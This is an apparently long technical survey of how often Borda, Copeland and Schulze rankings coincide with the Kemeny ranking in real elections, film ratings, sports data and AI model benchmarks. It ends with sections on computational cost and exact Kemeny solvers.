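Nobody seems to have published a broad count of how often Borda, Copeland or Schulze returns exactly the Kemeny ranking on real ballots. Even small counts are hard to find for the Schulze method. Markus Schulze compares his method's winners with those of minimax, ranked pairs and a related method called river, but not with Kemeny's.

Bachmeier and colleagues found no cycle in 294 of 354 tie-free PrefLib profiles. Schulze and Copeland must both return the Kemeny ranking when there is no cycle, so they match it completely on at least 83% of these profiles.

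The two methods differ on the remaining 60 profiles, which have cycles. Copeland always leaves a tie there, so any exact match depends on the tie-break. Schulze can match Kemeny without a tie-break, for example if every cycle is a separate block of three alternatives and its majorities differ in size. Schulze's rate across all profiles without tied majorities is therefore between 83% and 100%. This count excludes 185 majority graphs with ties. If Schulze failed on all of those and on all 60 with cycles, its rate would fall to 55%, but that assumption is very pessimistic because there are often several acceptable Kemeny rankings when a pair is evenly split.

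Borda has no such minimum, because it can miss the Kemeny ranking even without a cycle. The nearest evidence comes from Boehmer and colleagues, who compared Borda with exact Kemeny on simulated Mallows profiles with ten candidates and 100 voters, generating 10,000 profiles per noise level. The average normalised distance between the two rankings rose steadily from 0, when all ballots were identical, to about 0.1, when they were completely random.

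A distance of 0.1 means disagreement on 4.5 of the 45 pairs. Some of this may not be error, because a hundred random voters split evenly on about 8% of pairs, or 3.6 of the 45, and swapping such a pair doesn't change the Kemeny score if the two alternatives are adjacent in the ranking. Baldwin's method, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score, was about as far from the Kemeny ranking overall but often agreed with it on the top places. The reverse procedure, which repeatedly removes the Borda winner and gives it the next place from the top, tended to agree with the Kemeny ranking at the bottom.

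## Cycles and shared winners in real elections and surveys

Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze can produce different rankings only if majorities form a cycle or some pair ties. The share of elections with neither is therefore a minimum for how often the three methods agree, even in studies that never computed a Kemeny ranking. However, most researchers count Condorcet winners instead of cycles, and a Condorcet winner guarantees only that the methods agree on first place.

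### A shared winner is not a shared ranking

A Condorcet winner comes first under all three methods, but its existence doesn't determine the order of the other alternatives. With three alternatives and no ties, the methods still agree on the full order, because the two alternatives below the winner can't form a cycle. With four, the three alternatives below the winner can form a cycle, and the methods may then order them differently.

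The difference grows with the number of alternatives. Every tournament with a cycle contains a cycle of three, and five alternatives form 10 groups of three, while fifteen form 455. If each group had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a cycle, at most 1% of profiles with five alternatives would contain a cycle, compared with up to 45% of profiles with fifteen. Elections with a handful of candidates are therefore a poor guide to how often cycles occur in long league tables.

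### Political elections and opinion surveys

Political elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. *What difference does a voting rule make?* (Song, 2023) examined 115 local American elections and 1,022 surveys from Politbarometer, a long-running series of German political opinion polls. All the elections and all but one of the surveys had a Condorcet winner. Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze therefore choose the same winner in at least 1,136 of the 1,137 profiles.

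Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, collected a larger set of ballots to test a new voting method based on Google's PageRank algorithm.

| Ballots | Profiles | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

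The internet polls come from a free online voting service. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots, compared with thousands of ballots in a typical political election. Small polls have many tied pairs, and a tie can prevent an option from being a Condorcet winner without creating a cycle. The share of polls with a cycle may therefore be well below 26%.

The American figure includes 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association, all of which had a Condorcet winner. According to Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, earlier research by John Chamberlin and colleagues found no majority cycle in five of the association's elections, each with 11,000 to 15,000 ballots. In 2007 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found that different voting rules also gave closely matching results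 in the association's later elections.

Simulations based on survey data are consistent with these counts. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), more than 99% of the elections simulated from a large American survey had a Condorcet winner, so the choice of Condorcet method did not affect the results.

### What happens without a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić compared the winners under Schulze, minimax and ranked pairs in the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner. The three methods agreed in 14 of them, and the other two involved ties. The comparison did not include Kemeny, but the published margins determine its winner in three of the elections. In each, three candidates beat everyone else and form a cycle among themselves, so the Kemeny ranking reverses the narrowest defeat in the cycle and places the candidate who suffered it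 first.

| Election | Defeats within the cycle | Kemeny winner | Published Schulze winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland school board, 2022 | Hutchinson by 46, Resnick by 299, Manigo by 557 | Hutchinson | Hutchinson |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Arab by 15, Worlobah by 73, Gordon by 225 | Arab | Worlobah |
| West Garioch, Aberdeenshire, 2022 | Grant by 9, Smith by 14, Payne by 70 | Grant | Payne |

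Schulze and Kemeny should agree in all three if path strength means the majority margin. The two mismatches suggest that the published results use winning votes instead. For Minneapolis, it is possible to check this. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) gives the three leading candidates' Borda scores under the pessimistic convention. Together with the margins, these scores imply the following counts:

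- Arab beat Gordon by 4,322 to 4,097.
- Worlobah beat Arab by 4,054 to 4,039.
- Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,710 to 3,637.

The totals differ because many voters ranked neither candidate in a pair. Worlobah's win over Arab has the smallest margin, but Gordon's win over Worlobah has the fewest supporters. Schulze therefore returns Arab, Gordon, Worlobah when it uses margins, which matches the Kemeny ranking. It returns Worlobah, Arab, Gordon when it uses winning votes.

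Borda depends even more heavily on how it treats the short ballots in this election:

| Convention for unranked candidates | Borda ranking |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Arab, Gordon, Worlobah |
| Averaged | Arab, Worlobah, Gordon |
| Optimistic | Worlobah, Gordon, Arab |

The pessimistic and optimistic rankings are exact opposites, so a comparison of Borda or Schulze with Kemeny on ballots like these is informative only if readers are told which version it used.

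### Short ballots in Scotland

Short ballots are the norm in Scottish council elections. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) describes a contest in Edinburgh with seven candidates and 11,315 ballots. Voters ranked 3.2 candidates on average, and only 1,431 ballots (13%) were complete. A ballot that lists three of the seven candidates leaves six of the 21 pairs unordered. Most of these pairs involve candidates the voter cares little about, so the order near the bottom of the result may depend on relatively few voters.

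Duchin and Tapp also computed exact Kemeny rankings for 1,070 Scottish elections and compared them with the rankings that minimize the total footrule distance to the ballots, again treating unranked candidates pessimistically. The two rankings were identical in 74.6% of the elections. This is one of the few counts of exact matches with Kemeny on political ballots, but it is for footrule aggregation, which Duchin and Tapp call the Borda median rule, rather than the Borda count. They also describe the centre of an election as the best ballot that someone actually cast, so they may not have considered every possible ranking.

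Even with that uncertainty, 74.6% is far below the 98.7% of Scottish elections that have a Condorcet winner. A positional method can miss the Kemeny ranking in many elections that have a Condorcet winner.

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, tested the Borda count on the Scottish elections. For each ranking, they found the pair of candidates whose order the fewest voters agreed with. If the share who agreed was $\alpha<\tfrac12$, the ranking scored $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$; otherwise it scored 1. Borda consistently scored highest of the five rules they tested, but none of the other four (plurality, two versions of approval voting and the single transferable vote) is a Condorcet method. Schulze with margins always achieves the highest possible score on this measure, because it minimizes the largest overruled majority.

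### Millions of elections from film ratings

Mattei and colleagues counted cycles using the one-to-five-star film ratings that Netflix released for a public competition. They treated a group of three or four films as an election if at least 350 users had each rated every film in the group with no ties, and those users were the voters. This produced about 14.0 million elections with three films and 11.4 million with four.

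The table adds up the published counts for four films.

| Position of the cycle | Elections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below a Condorcet winner | 22,638 | 0.20% |
| Includes the top film but not all four | 16,401 | 0.14% |
| Includes all four films | 5,402 | 0.05% |

If the categories do not overlap, 0.39% of the elections had a cycle, and about half of those still had a Condorcet winner. Counting only Condorcet winners would have missed those cycles. Mattei and colleagues suggest that cycles are common in the lower places because voters are indifferent to the alternatives there or find it hard to tell them apart.

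Apart from profiles with tied pairs or equal majorities, Schulze and Kemeny agree on any cycle of three films, so their full rankings can differ only when a cycle includes all four. They therefore match in at least 99.95% of these elections. Copeland matches Kemeny in at least 99.6%, and in most of the others it leaves a tie that a suitable tie-break could resolve to give the Kemeny ranking.

Mattei and colleagues also compared Borda with the Copeland ranking, which is almost always the Kemeny ranking when cycles are this rare. On their measure, which is based on rank correlation, Borda agreed with Copeland about 98% of the time. When there was a Condorcet winner, Borda elected it about 95% of the time.

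The same films and users appear in many of the elections, so the elections are far from independent and the evidence is weaker than their very large number makes it look. Users who gave two of the films the same rating did not count as voters, and Mattei and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the share of elections with a Condorcet winner. The method also cannot test elections with more than five films, because a five-star scale cannot rank more than five without ties.

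### Sports, music charts and city rankings

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, studied elections with more alternatives. From each of 12 groups of rankings, including sports results, music charts and university rankings, they drew 500 elections with 15 alternatives and 30 voters. Only 86% of these elections had a Condorcet winner. In an earlier study by Sergey Popov and colleagues, the share was 93.3% in one data set and above 99.7% in all the others.

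Boehmer and Schaar compared the winners under Borda and Copeland, but not Kemeny. The last column therefore gives a range for how often Borda and Kemeny chose the same winner. Kemeny always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so in those elections the two agree only if Borda elects that winner too. It is uncertain how often they agree in elections without a Condorcet winner, so the lower figure assumes they never do and the upper figure assumes they always do.

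| Rankings | With a Condorcet winner | Borda elects it, if it exists | Borda and Copeland agree | Borda and Kemeny agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Formula 1 seasons | 80% | 77% | – | 62–82% |
| Cities | 37% | 84% | 69% | 31–94% |
| All 12 groups | 86% | 88% | 84% | 76–90% |

The boxing figures are high because each voter is one week's official ranking, and these rankings change little from week to week. In the city data, each voter is a quality-of-life indicator, such as healthcare or pollution. Large cities tend to do well on healthcare and badly on pollution, so the voters' rankings often conflict.

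Copeland and Kemeny share a winner in at least 86% of the elections, and Schulze and Kemeny do so in more. In another 8% of the elections, some alternative lost to no other but tied with at least one. Moving such an alternative to the top of a ranking cannot raise the Kemeny score, so it comes first in some Kemeny ranking. No path leads to it, so no alternative can rank above it under Schulze. Schulze and Kemeny therefore share at least one winner in about 94% of all the elections, and in 65% of those based on city rankings. Copeland is not guaranteed to share a winner with Kemeny in the additional 8%, because it can rank an unbeaten alternative below one with more wins.

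When there was no Condorcet winner, Borda and Copeland agreed much less often, in 60% of the city elections and 56% of the others. Some of these disagreements came from the tie-break. Boehmer and Schaar broke ties by a fixed order of the names, so two methods could share a winner and still count as disagreeing. In the longer version of their study, they report that Copeland produced tied winners in 37% of the elections without a Condorcet winner, compared with 3% for Borda.

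The longer version also compares complete rankings, and this comparison includes Kemeny. In the boxing data, the average rank correlation between Copeland and Kemeny was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. Across all 12 groups, Kemeny, Borda and Copeland were the only rules whose average correlations with one another exceeded 0.5. This result is much weaker than the agreement on winners. Part of the difference may come from ties, since 30 random voters split evenly on about 14% of pairs.

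The averages across the 12 groups give each group equal weight, although the city group comes from a single set of 12 indicators.

### A theorem about large electorates

The data from political elections seem to conflict with a theoretical result. *How Likely Are Two Voting Rules Different?* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies the chance that two rules choose different winners as the number of voters grows. It also considers drastic differences, in which one rule's winner is the other's loser. Under mild assumptions, the maximum probability of a drastic difference is $\Theta(1)$ for most pairs of rules considered, so it stays above some positive constant however many voters take part. The abstract lists positional scoring rules, Copeland, ranked pairs and the single transferable vote, but not Kemeny or Schulze.

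The theorem concerns a maximum over the underlying preferences that an adversary can choose for the voters, before independent random noise changes their ballots. Xia also used this smoothed framework to study ties. The adversary can choose almost perfectly balanced preferences, which real electorates rarely have. The constant may also be very small. A difference in one election out of a thousand, however large the electorate, would be $\Theta(1)$ but hard to detect in the data on political elections.

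Uniformly random ballots show how disagreement can persist in large electorates. With three candidates, a voter who ranks A above B is more likely to rank A above C too, and the correlation between the two preferences is 1/3. In a very large electorate, the chance that A beats both rivals is therefore

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\approx 0.304.$$

The chance that one of the three is a Condorcet winner is three times this, or 91.2%, which leaves an 8.8% chance of a cycle. Adding voters does not reduce the chance of a cycle, because no candidate has an underlying lead that would show up with more votes.

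When there are many voters, even a small lead in the underlying preferences is unlikely to be reversed by chance. If each voter independently has a 52% chance of preferring A to B, then with 10,000 voters A's expected margin is 400 votes and its standard deviation is about 100, so B is very unlikely to win. With 30 voters, the expected margin is only 1.2 votes and the standard deviation is about 5.5, so chance often reverses the majority. So if the underlying preferences contain no cycle, a large electorate usually won't have one either, but a small sample from it may.

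Adding voters does not remove a cycle in the underlying preferences. Boehmer and Schaar's city elections draw all their voters from the same 12 indicators, so if the majorities among those indicators form a cycle, a larger sample would only reproduce it more reliably.

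## Agreement in rankings of AI systems

Developers usually compare AI systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score for each. Averaging the scores to rank the systems makes little sense if the tasks use different scales. In *What Are the Best Systems?* (2022), Pierre Colombo and colleagues proposed ranking language systems on each task and combining the rankings with a voting method. They aimed for the Kemeny ranking and introduced Borda to AI benchmarks as a fast substitute for it.

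When voting methods are used to rank AI models, the models are the alternatives, and a voter can be a task, a single question, or a judge who ranks the models' answers. Researchers have run several voting methods on the same AI results, but they mostly compared the rankings with average accuracy or human preferences, so agreement with Kemeny often has to be inferred.

### Pass-or-fail questions

Many benchmarks record only whether a model solved a question. Each question's ballot therefore ties the models that solved it for first and the rest for last. If 8 of 20 models solve a question, its ballot ties 94 of the 190 pairs of models.

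If each model attempts each question once, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side, the four methods must agree. A question that models a and b both solve, or both fail, does not affect the margin between them, so the margin of a over b is the number of questions a solves minus the number b solves. These margins are additive, so Borda returns the majority order, as Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze do. That order is the order of accuracy, except that Kemeny may rank two equally accurate models either way. Agreement on such a benchmark follows from arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the methods would agree elsewhere.

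When models attempt each question several times, a ballot can rank them by their number of successes on that question, and the voting methods can then disagree with a ranking by total successes. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and each attempts three questions 80 times. A succeeds 50, 50 and 0 times, and B succeeds 49, 49 and 80 times. B has 178 successes in total and A has 100, but all four voting methods put A first because A wins two of the three questions and a ballot does not show how large a lead is.

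### Twenty models and four mathematics contests

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, applied 72 ranking methods, including exact Kemeny, to the results of 20 reasoning models. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). Each contest has 30 questions, and each model attempted every question 80 times.

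They compare each method's ranking with the ranking by average accuracy over all attempts, not with the Kemeny ranking. They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For 20 models without ties, each reversed pair lowers tau by about 0.01. The table shows how closely the other 71 methods matched the accuracy ranking.

| Questions | Median tau | Reversed pairs at the median, out of 190 | Lowest tau | Methods with exactly the same ranking |
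|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.989 | 1 | 0.682 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.947 | 5 | 0.771 | 19 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.989 | 1 | 0.758 | 34 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.968 | 3 | 0.789 | 26 |
| All 120 questions | 0.989 | 1 | 0.748 | 22 |

None of the four methods (Borda, Copeland, Schulze and Kemeny) matches the accuracy ranking exactly on any single contest, and only Kemeny matches it on the pooled questions. Each method's tau with accuracy is at least 0.85 on every set of questions, so each reverses at most about 14 of the 190 pairs of systems. This only loosely limits how much the methods differ from one another, since two rankings that each differ from a third on 14 pairs can differ from each other on 28.

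Hariri and colleagues' appendices also give each method's average tau with all the others, but only for the highest and lowest groups. Some figures are therefore missing, including all those for these four methods on AIME 2025 and HMMT.

| Questions | Borda | Copeland | Schulze | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.9179 | 0.9108 | 0.9045 | – |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.9399 | 0.9376 | – | – |
| All 120 questions | 0.9557 | 0.9602 | 0.9602 | 0.9616 |

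These averages help show which rankings were identical, although they do not measure agreement with Kemeny. Two methods with the same ranking must have the same average, and Hariri and colleagues list such methods together. On AIME 2024, Borda, Copeland and Schulze have three different averages, and Kemeny is not listed with any of them, so the four methods returned four different rankings.

At least one majority cycle must have occurred on AIME 2024, because two versions of Schulze have different averages there. The version in the table counts a question on which two models tie as half a vote for each, and the other version ignores such questions. The two versions can give different rankings only if there is a cycle, because otherwise the strength of the paths does not matter.

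The methods are much closer on the pooled questions. Kemeny's ranking there is the accuracy ranking, so the other three methods also differ from Kemeny by at most about 14 reversed pairs. Copeland, both versions of Schulze and four versions of ranked pairs have the same average, so they almost certainly produce the same ranking. The most likely reason that this ranking differs from Kemeny's is that two models tied in their contest. Copeland and Schulze can leave them tied, but the Kemeny solver has to put one first. If so, Copeland and Schulze did not reverse any pair in the Kemeny ranking.

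The number of attempts mattered more than the choice among these methods. With one attempt at each of the 120 questions, Hariri and colleagues found an average tau of 0.865 between the Borda ranking and the ranking by accuracy over all 80 attempts, or about 13 reversed pairs. Copeland and Schulze had the same average, because all three methods must give the same ranking when ballots are pass-or-fail. Kemeny did not share this average, presumably because it had to break ties between equally accurate models.

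### Five models and 15,000 ballots

Ballots without ties are a better test. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared five versions of a language model. One was the base model, and the other four had further training on people's preferences between answers. The training data came from these groups:

- a panel of 145 people, drawn at random to match the American population on seven characteristics
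- a ready-made American subset of the raters
- all raters, weighted by their chance of being drawn for such a panel
- all raters, unweighted

GPT-5.2 then ranked the five versions' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, producing 15,000 complete ballots. Borda and Kemeny both ranked the versions in the order of the list, with the base model last. They gave the same order in all three model sizes tested, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

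The study also reports a Copeland ranking with the same order, but its "Copeland" score adds up the majority margins instead of counting victories. This makes it the Borda score on another scale, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The published win rates do not cover all ten pairs, so they are not enough to reconstruct the true Copeland ranking with certainty. Another of the study's six methods fits a Mallows model, whose most probable true ranking is the Kemeny ranking by definition.

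Sana and colleagues drew 1,000 new sets of ballots at random from the original 15,000, with repeats allowed, and computed the Kemeny ranking of each. For the smallest model, 94% of these rankings were the same as the original Kemeny ranking, which the study reports as an "exact match" of 0.94. For the two larger models, the share was 100%. These figures do not measure agreement between Kemeny and other methods.

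The 0.94 probably overstates the stability of the ranking. The random draws treated all the ballots as independent, but the five ballots on each question tend to be alike, with an average tau between them of 0.776 for the largest model. Drawing whole questions, each with its five ballots, would have been a stricter test.

### The middle places in the Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest tested AI agents in social situations such as haggling, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All the agents used the same language model, so they differed only in the code around it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) ranked 26 agents by Elo ratings and recomputed the results with several voting methods, but not Borda, Schulze or Kemeny. One method, iterative maximal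 lotteries, ranks agents by repeatedly finding the best lottery over those that remain.

| Agent's team | Elo | Iterative maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai | 1 | 1 | 1 | tied 1 |
| SSCT | 3 | 2 | 6 | tied 1 |
| taehun | 4 | 4 | tied 2 | 8 |
| xaurish | 7 | 3 | tied 2 | tied 6 |
| code_agent | 8 | 8 | tied 7 | 15 |

Although Smith and colleagues did not compute a Kemeny ranking, the Copeland scores determine part of it. Adding them up from the top, as in Truchon's test for a Condorcet partition, divides the agents into blocks of 1, 7, 17 and 1. Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze must therefore agree on which agent comes first, which seven come next, which seventeen follow and which comes last. This fixes the order of 168 of the 325 pairs. The partition allows the taehun agent, for instance, to finish anywhere from second to eighth.

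The ranked-pairs column is harder to trust. The in2ai agent has a Copeland score of 25, so it beat all 25 other agents and is the Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs always puts a Condorcet winner alone in first place, because no cycle can include any of its victories, but the published scores tie in2ai with SSCT. They also place the agent that lost all 25 contests above another agent, although ranked pairs always puts such an agent last. The Copeland and ranked-pairs columns therefore cannot both be correct for the same ballots, and some of the differences between the columns may not come from the voting methods.

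Changing the opponents affected the rankings more than most changes of method did. Six agents went on to a final in which they played one another. Smith and colleagues report that every method gave the same top three in the final, with taehun first. The in2ai agent, which had led the first round, came last under Elo.

### Language models that judge one another

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions and then rank all six anonymous answers to each, including their own. Each question produced a profile with six voters and six alternatives. Gao and colleagues used several methods to combine the ballots for each question and compared the results with the models' overall ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers.

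The table gives the average agreement with the human ranking on one set of general questions. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Dodgson's method, included for comparison, scores each alternative by the number of swaps between adjacent alternatives on the ballots needed to make it a Condorcet winner.

| Method | Average Pearson correlation | Average tau |
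|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |

Gao and colleagues recommend Kemeny, which has the highest Pearson correlation here, but Dodgson has a higher tau. Copeland has a higher Pearson correlation than Borda but a lower tau. The differences are small. Assuming no ties, the average tau values correspond to about 4.8 wrong pairs out of 15 for Kemeny, 4.9 for Borda and 5.1 for Copeland. The median tau is 0.467 for all three, which corresponds to four wrong pairs.

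These results do not show how often Borda or Copeland matched Kemeny, because two different rankings can be equally far from the human ranking. A model that people prefer overall may also answer a particular question poorly, and a good ranking of the answers to that question should then disagree with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. With only six voters, many pairs are likely to be tied three to three, so some of the differences may come from how each method breaks ties.

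### Few models and clear gaps

Ranking methods are much more likely to agree completely on five models, which form only 10 pairs, than on twenty, which form 190. The matching orders that Sana and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence than a match on a long leaderboard would be.

Large differences in quality also help, but some of the systems in these rankings were close. In the study by Sana and colleagues, the largest model's version trained on weighted raters beat the one trained on all raters in only 52% of comparisons, though with 15,000 ballots that was enough for a stable majority. On HMMT, the models' accuracy ranged from 8% to 55%, yet four of them scored between 44.7% and 46.4%. A benchmark may clearly separate the best models from the worst even when the order of those in between depends on a few questions.

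Adding questions can settle such close contests if the questions all test similar abilities. This may be why the four methods gave four different rankings on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 but nearly agreed on the pooled 120. All of those questions were mathematical, however. A benchmark that combines mathematics, writing and negotiation could resemble the city rankings and contain cycles that more questions of the same kinds would not remove.

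## Running times and the reach of exact Kemeny computation

The running times of Borda, Copeland and Schulze differ greatly on large profiles. Exact Kemeny solvers have improved enough to handle many real profiles with hundreds of alternatives, so these no longer require a substitute.

### Counting the steps

The Borda count needs one pass over the ballots. Each place on a ballot adds points to one alternative's total, so $n$ ballots over $m$ alternatives take $nm$ additions. Copeland and Schulze first build the pairwise matrix, to which each ballot adds one vote for each of its $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Copeland then checks each pair once to see which alternative won it. Schulze instead runs three nested loops, which take $m(m-1)(m-2)$ steps.

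The table gives approximate numbers of steps for 1,000 ballots.

| Task | 100 alternatives | 10,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda: add up the points | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Copeland and Schulze: fill in the matrix | 5 million | 50 billion |
| Copeland: count the wins | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Schulze: find the strongest paths | 1 million | 1 trillion |

At a billion steps per second, ranking 10,000 alternatives would take a hundredth of a second with Borda, 50 seconds with Copeland and about 17 minutes with Schulze. With 100 alternatives, all three finish almost instantly.

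Filling in the matrix takes up nearly all of Copeland's running time, because counting the wins takes about as many steps as entering one more ballot. For Schulze, filling in the matrix takes longer than computing the paths only if $nm^2/2$ exceeds $m^3$, that is, if there are more than two voters per alternative. The matrix therefore takes longer with 100 alternatives and 1,000 voters, but with 10,000 alternatives it would take longer only if there were over 20,000 voters. The faster Schulze algorithms described earlier reduce the time needed to compute the paths.

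Memory can become the limit before running time does. The pairwise matrix for 100,000 alternatives has 10 billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, while Borda needs to store only 100,000 totals.

### Measured times with fairness constraints

In *MANI-Rank*, Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022) added fairness constraints to Borda, Copeland, Schulze and Kemeny, and timed them on simulated ballots. Such constraints suit tasks like ranking scholarship applicants. For each group, such as women or Black women, they consider every pair of one member and one outsider, and compute the share of pairs in which the member ranks higher. A share of 0.5 means equal treatment, and the shares of comparable groups may differ by no more than a chosen threshold.

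The fair versions of Borda, Copeland and Schulze start from the ordinary ranking and swap candidates from the most favoured group with lower-placed ones from the least favoured until the ranking meets the threshold. The fair version of Kemeny adds the threshold as a constraint in an exact solver.

These are the times for the Borda version with 100 candidates and a strict threshold of 0.1.

| Rankings | Seconds |
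|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 million | 9.4 |
| 10 million | 50.8 |

The first 4.8 seconds hardly depend on the number of rankings and are probably spent on the fairness swaps. Each additional million rankings adds about 4.6 seconds, as expected from a single pass over the ballots.

The second test used 100 rankings, a looser threshold of 0.33 and a growing number of candidates.

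| Candidates | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 31 |
| 20,000 | 121 |
| 30,000 | 273 |
| 40,000 | 482 |
| 50,000 | 749 |
| 100,000 | 3,007 |

Doubling the candidates from 50,000 to 100,000 quadruples the total time but only doubles the time for the Borda pass, so the swaps are again the likely cause. At the speed of the first test, the Borda pass would take about half a second of the 50 minutes. The two tables are not directly comparable because the second test needed fewer swaps, which is probably why it ranked 1,000 candidates faster than the first test ranked 100.

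Cachel and colleagues show the other methods' times only in charts. As the number of rankings grew, ordinary exact Kemeny was in the same speed group as the fair versions of Copeland and Schulze, and Borda was faster than all of them. But the ballots made the Kemeny ranking easy to compute. In the Mallows model they used, each voter had a 65% chance of correctly ordering two neighbours in the true ranking, so a majority cycle is extremely unlikely with 1,000 voters. As the number of candidates grew, the exact methods became the slowest and the computer's memory limited them. Schulze was the next slowest, followed by Copeland and then Borda.

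### Kemeny as an integer program

For up to about 20 alternatives, an exact method can work through subsets of the alternatives instead of complete rankings. To find the best order of a subset, it tries each member in last place and looks up the best order of the rest, which it has already computed. Twenty alternatives have only about a million subsets, but each further alternative doubles that number, so 40 have about a trillion.

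Larger profiles call for an integer program. Let $x_{ab}$ be 1 if the ranking puts $a$ above $b$ and 0 otherwise. The task is to minimize

$$\sum_{a\neq b}N(b,a)\,x_{ab}$$

subject to $x_{ab}+x_{ba}=1$ for every pair and $x_{ab}+x_{bc}+x_{ca}\leq 2$ for every three alternatives. The sum is the Kemeny score, because putting $a$ above $b$ disagrees with the $N(b,a)$ voters who prefer $b$. The first constraint gives each pair exactly one order, and the second forbids cycles of three, which rules out longer cycles too.

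A solver first lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve and gives a lower bound on the Kemeny score. If all the values in the solution are 0 or 1, they describe a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the solver picks a pair with a fractional value, tries both orders, and abandons any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best ranking found so far.

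The program grows quickly with the number of alternatives. With 100, it has 4,950 pairs to decide and 323,400 constraints on groups of three. With 1,000, it has about 500,000 pairs and 332 million constraints, and just writing them out takes substantial time and memory.

### Settling pairs in advance

Data reduction settles some pairs before the solver starts. The simplest form is the Condorcet partition, which lets the solver handle each block separately. In *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier used a version that allows ties. If no member of a group loses to an outsider, some Kemeny ranking puts the whole group first. They also tried a rule based on three-quarters majorities, but proved that it cannot reduce a profile further once the rule that allows ties has finished.

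The rules were tested on web searches, using only pages that all four search engines returned. The table gives the results for five searches, and the times cover only the reduction.

| Search | Pages | Seconds | Blocks left to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholism | 115 | 0.10 | none |
| Blues | 112 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Shakespeare | 163 | 0.26 | 10 and 6 |
| Mutual funds | 128 | 2.08 | 45, 5 and 49 |
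| Telecommuting | 131 | 1.60 | 109 |

Together with exact algorithms for the remaining blocks, the rules solved 22 of the 36 searches within five minutes. Without the rules, none of the exact algorithms could solve any search with more than 50 pages. In every unsolved search, the rules still determined at least the first seven places of the ranking.

Kemeny rankings were easier to compute for sports results. Betzler and colleagues ranked the drivers in each Formula 1 season from 1970 to 2008, with up to 28 drivers, in milliseconds for every year except 1983, which left a block of 19 drivers and took less than a minute. Their largest profile ranked 1,349 mathematicians by the number of search results for their names. The rules fixed only the first 31 and last 31 places and left the other 1,287 unordered.

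Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, developed the full version of the single-pair test described earlier, which can settle pairs inside a block. The simple version compares $x$'s margin over $y$ with the cost of moving $x$ up or the cost of moving $y$ down. The full version compares it with a weighted average of the two costs, because at least one of the moves costs no more than the average. With $\mu$ for margins, every Kemeny ranking puts $x$ above $y$ if

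$$\mu(x,y)>\min_{0\leq\alpha\leq1}\sum_z\max\big(0,\ \alpha\,\mu(y,z)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu(z,x)\big).$$

The sum includes only alternatives $z$ that could still lie between $y$ and $x$, and each settled pair can rule some of these out. In the 45-voter example, the test settles five pairs, which reduces the number of possible rankings from 120 to 9.

A second version of the test also accepts some pairs for which the two sides are equal. It guarantees that at least one Kemeny ranking survives, but it may rule out others. In an example with four voters and eight alternatives, the first version settles 24 of the 28 pairs and the second settles the other four, which gives a complete Kemeny ranking without search.

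### Hundreds of alternatives in seconds

Phung and Hamel ran their method on PrefLib's complete rankings without ties, using a MacBook Air and the commercial solver Gurobi. The table covers profiles with at least 20 alternatives and a block of at least three. It combines the published group averages and compares the method with a baseline that uses only the Condorcet partition and the solver.

| Alternatives | Largest block | Profiles | Average alternatives | Seconds with pairs settled first | Seconds for the baseline |
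|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | up to 200 | 586 | 35 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 81–120 | up to 200 | 1,351 | 115 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
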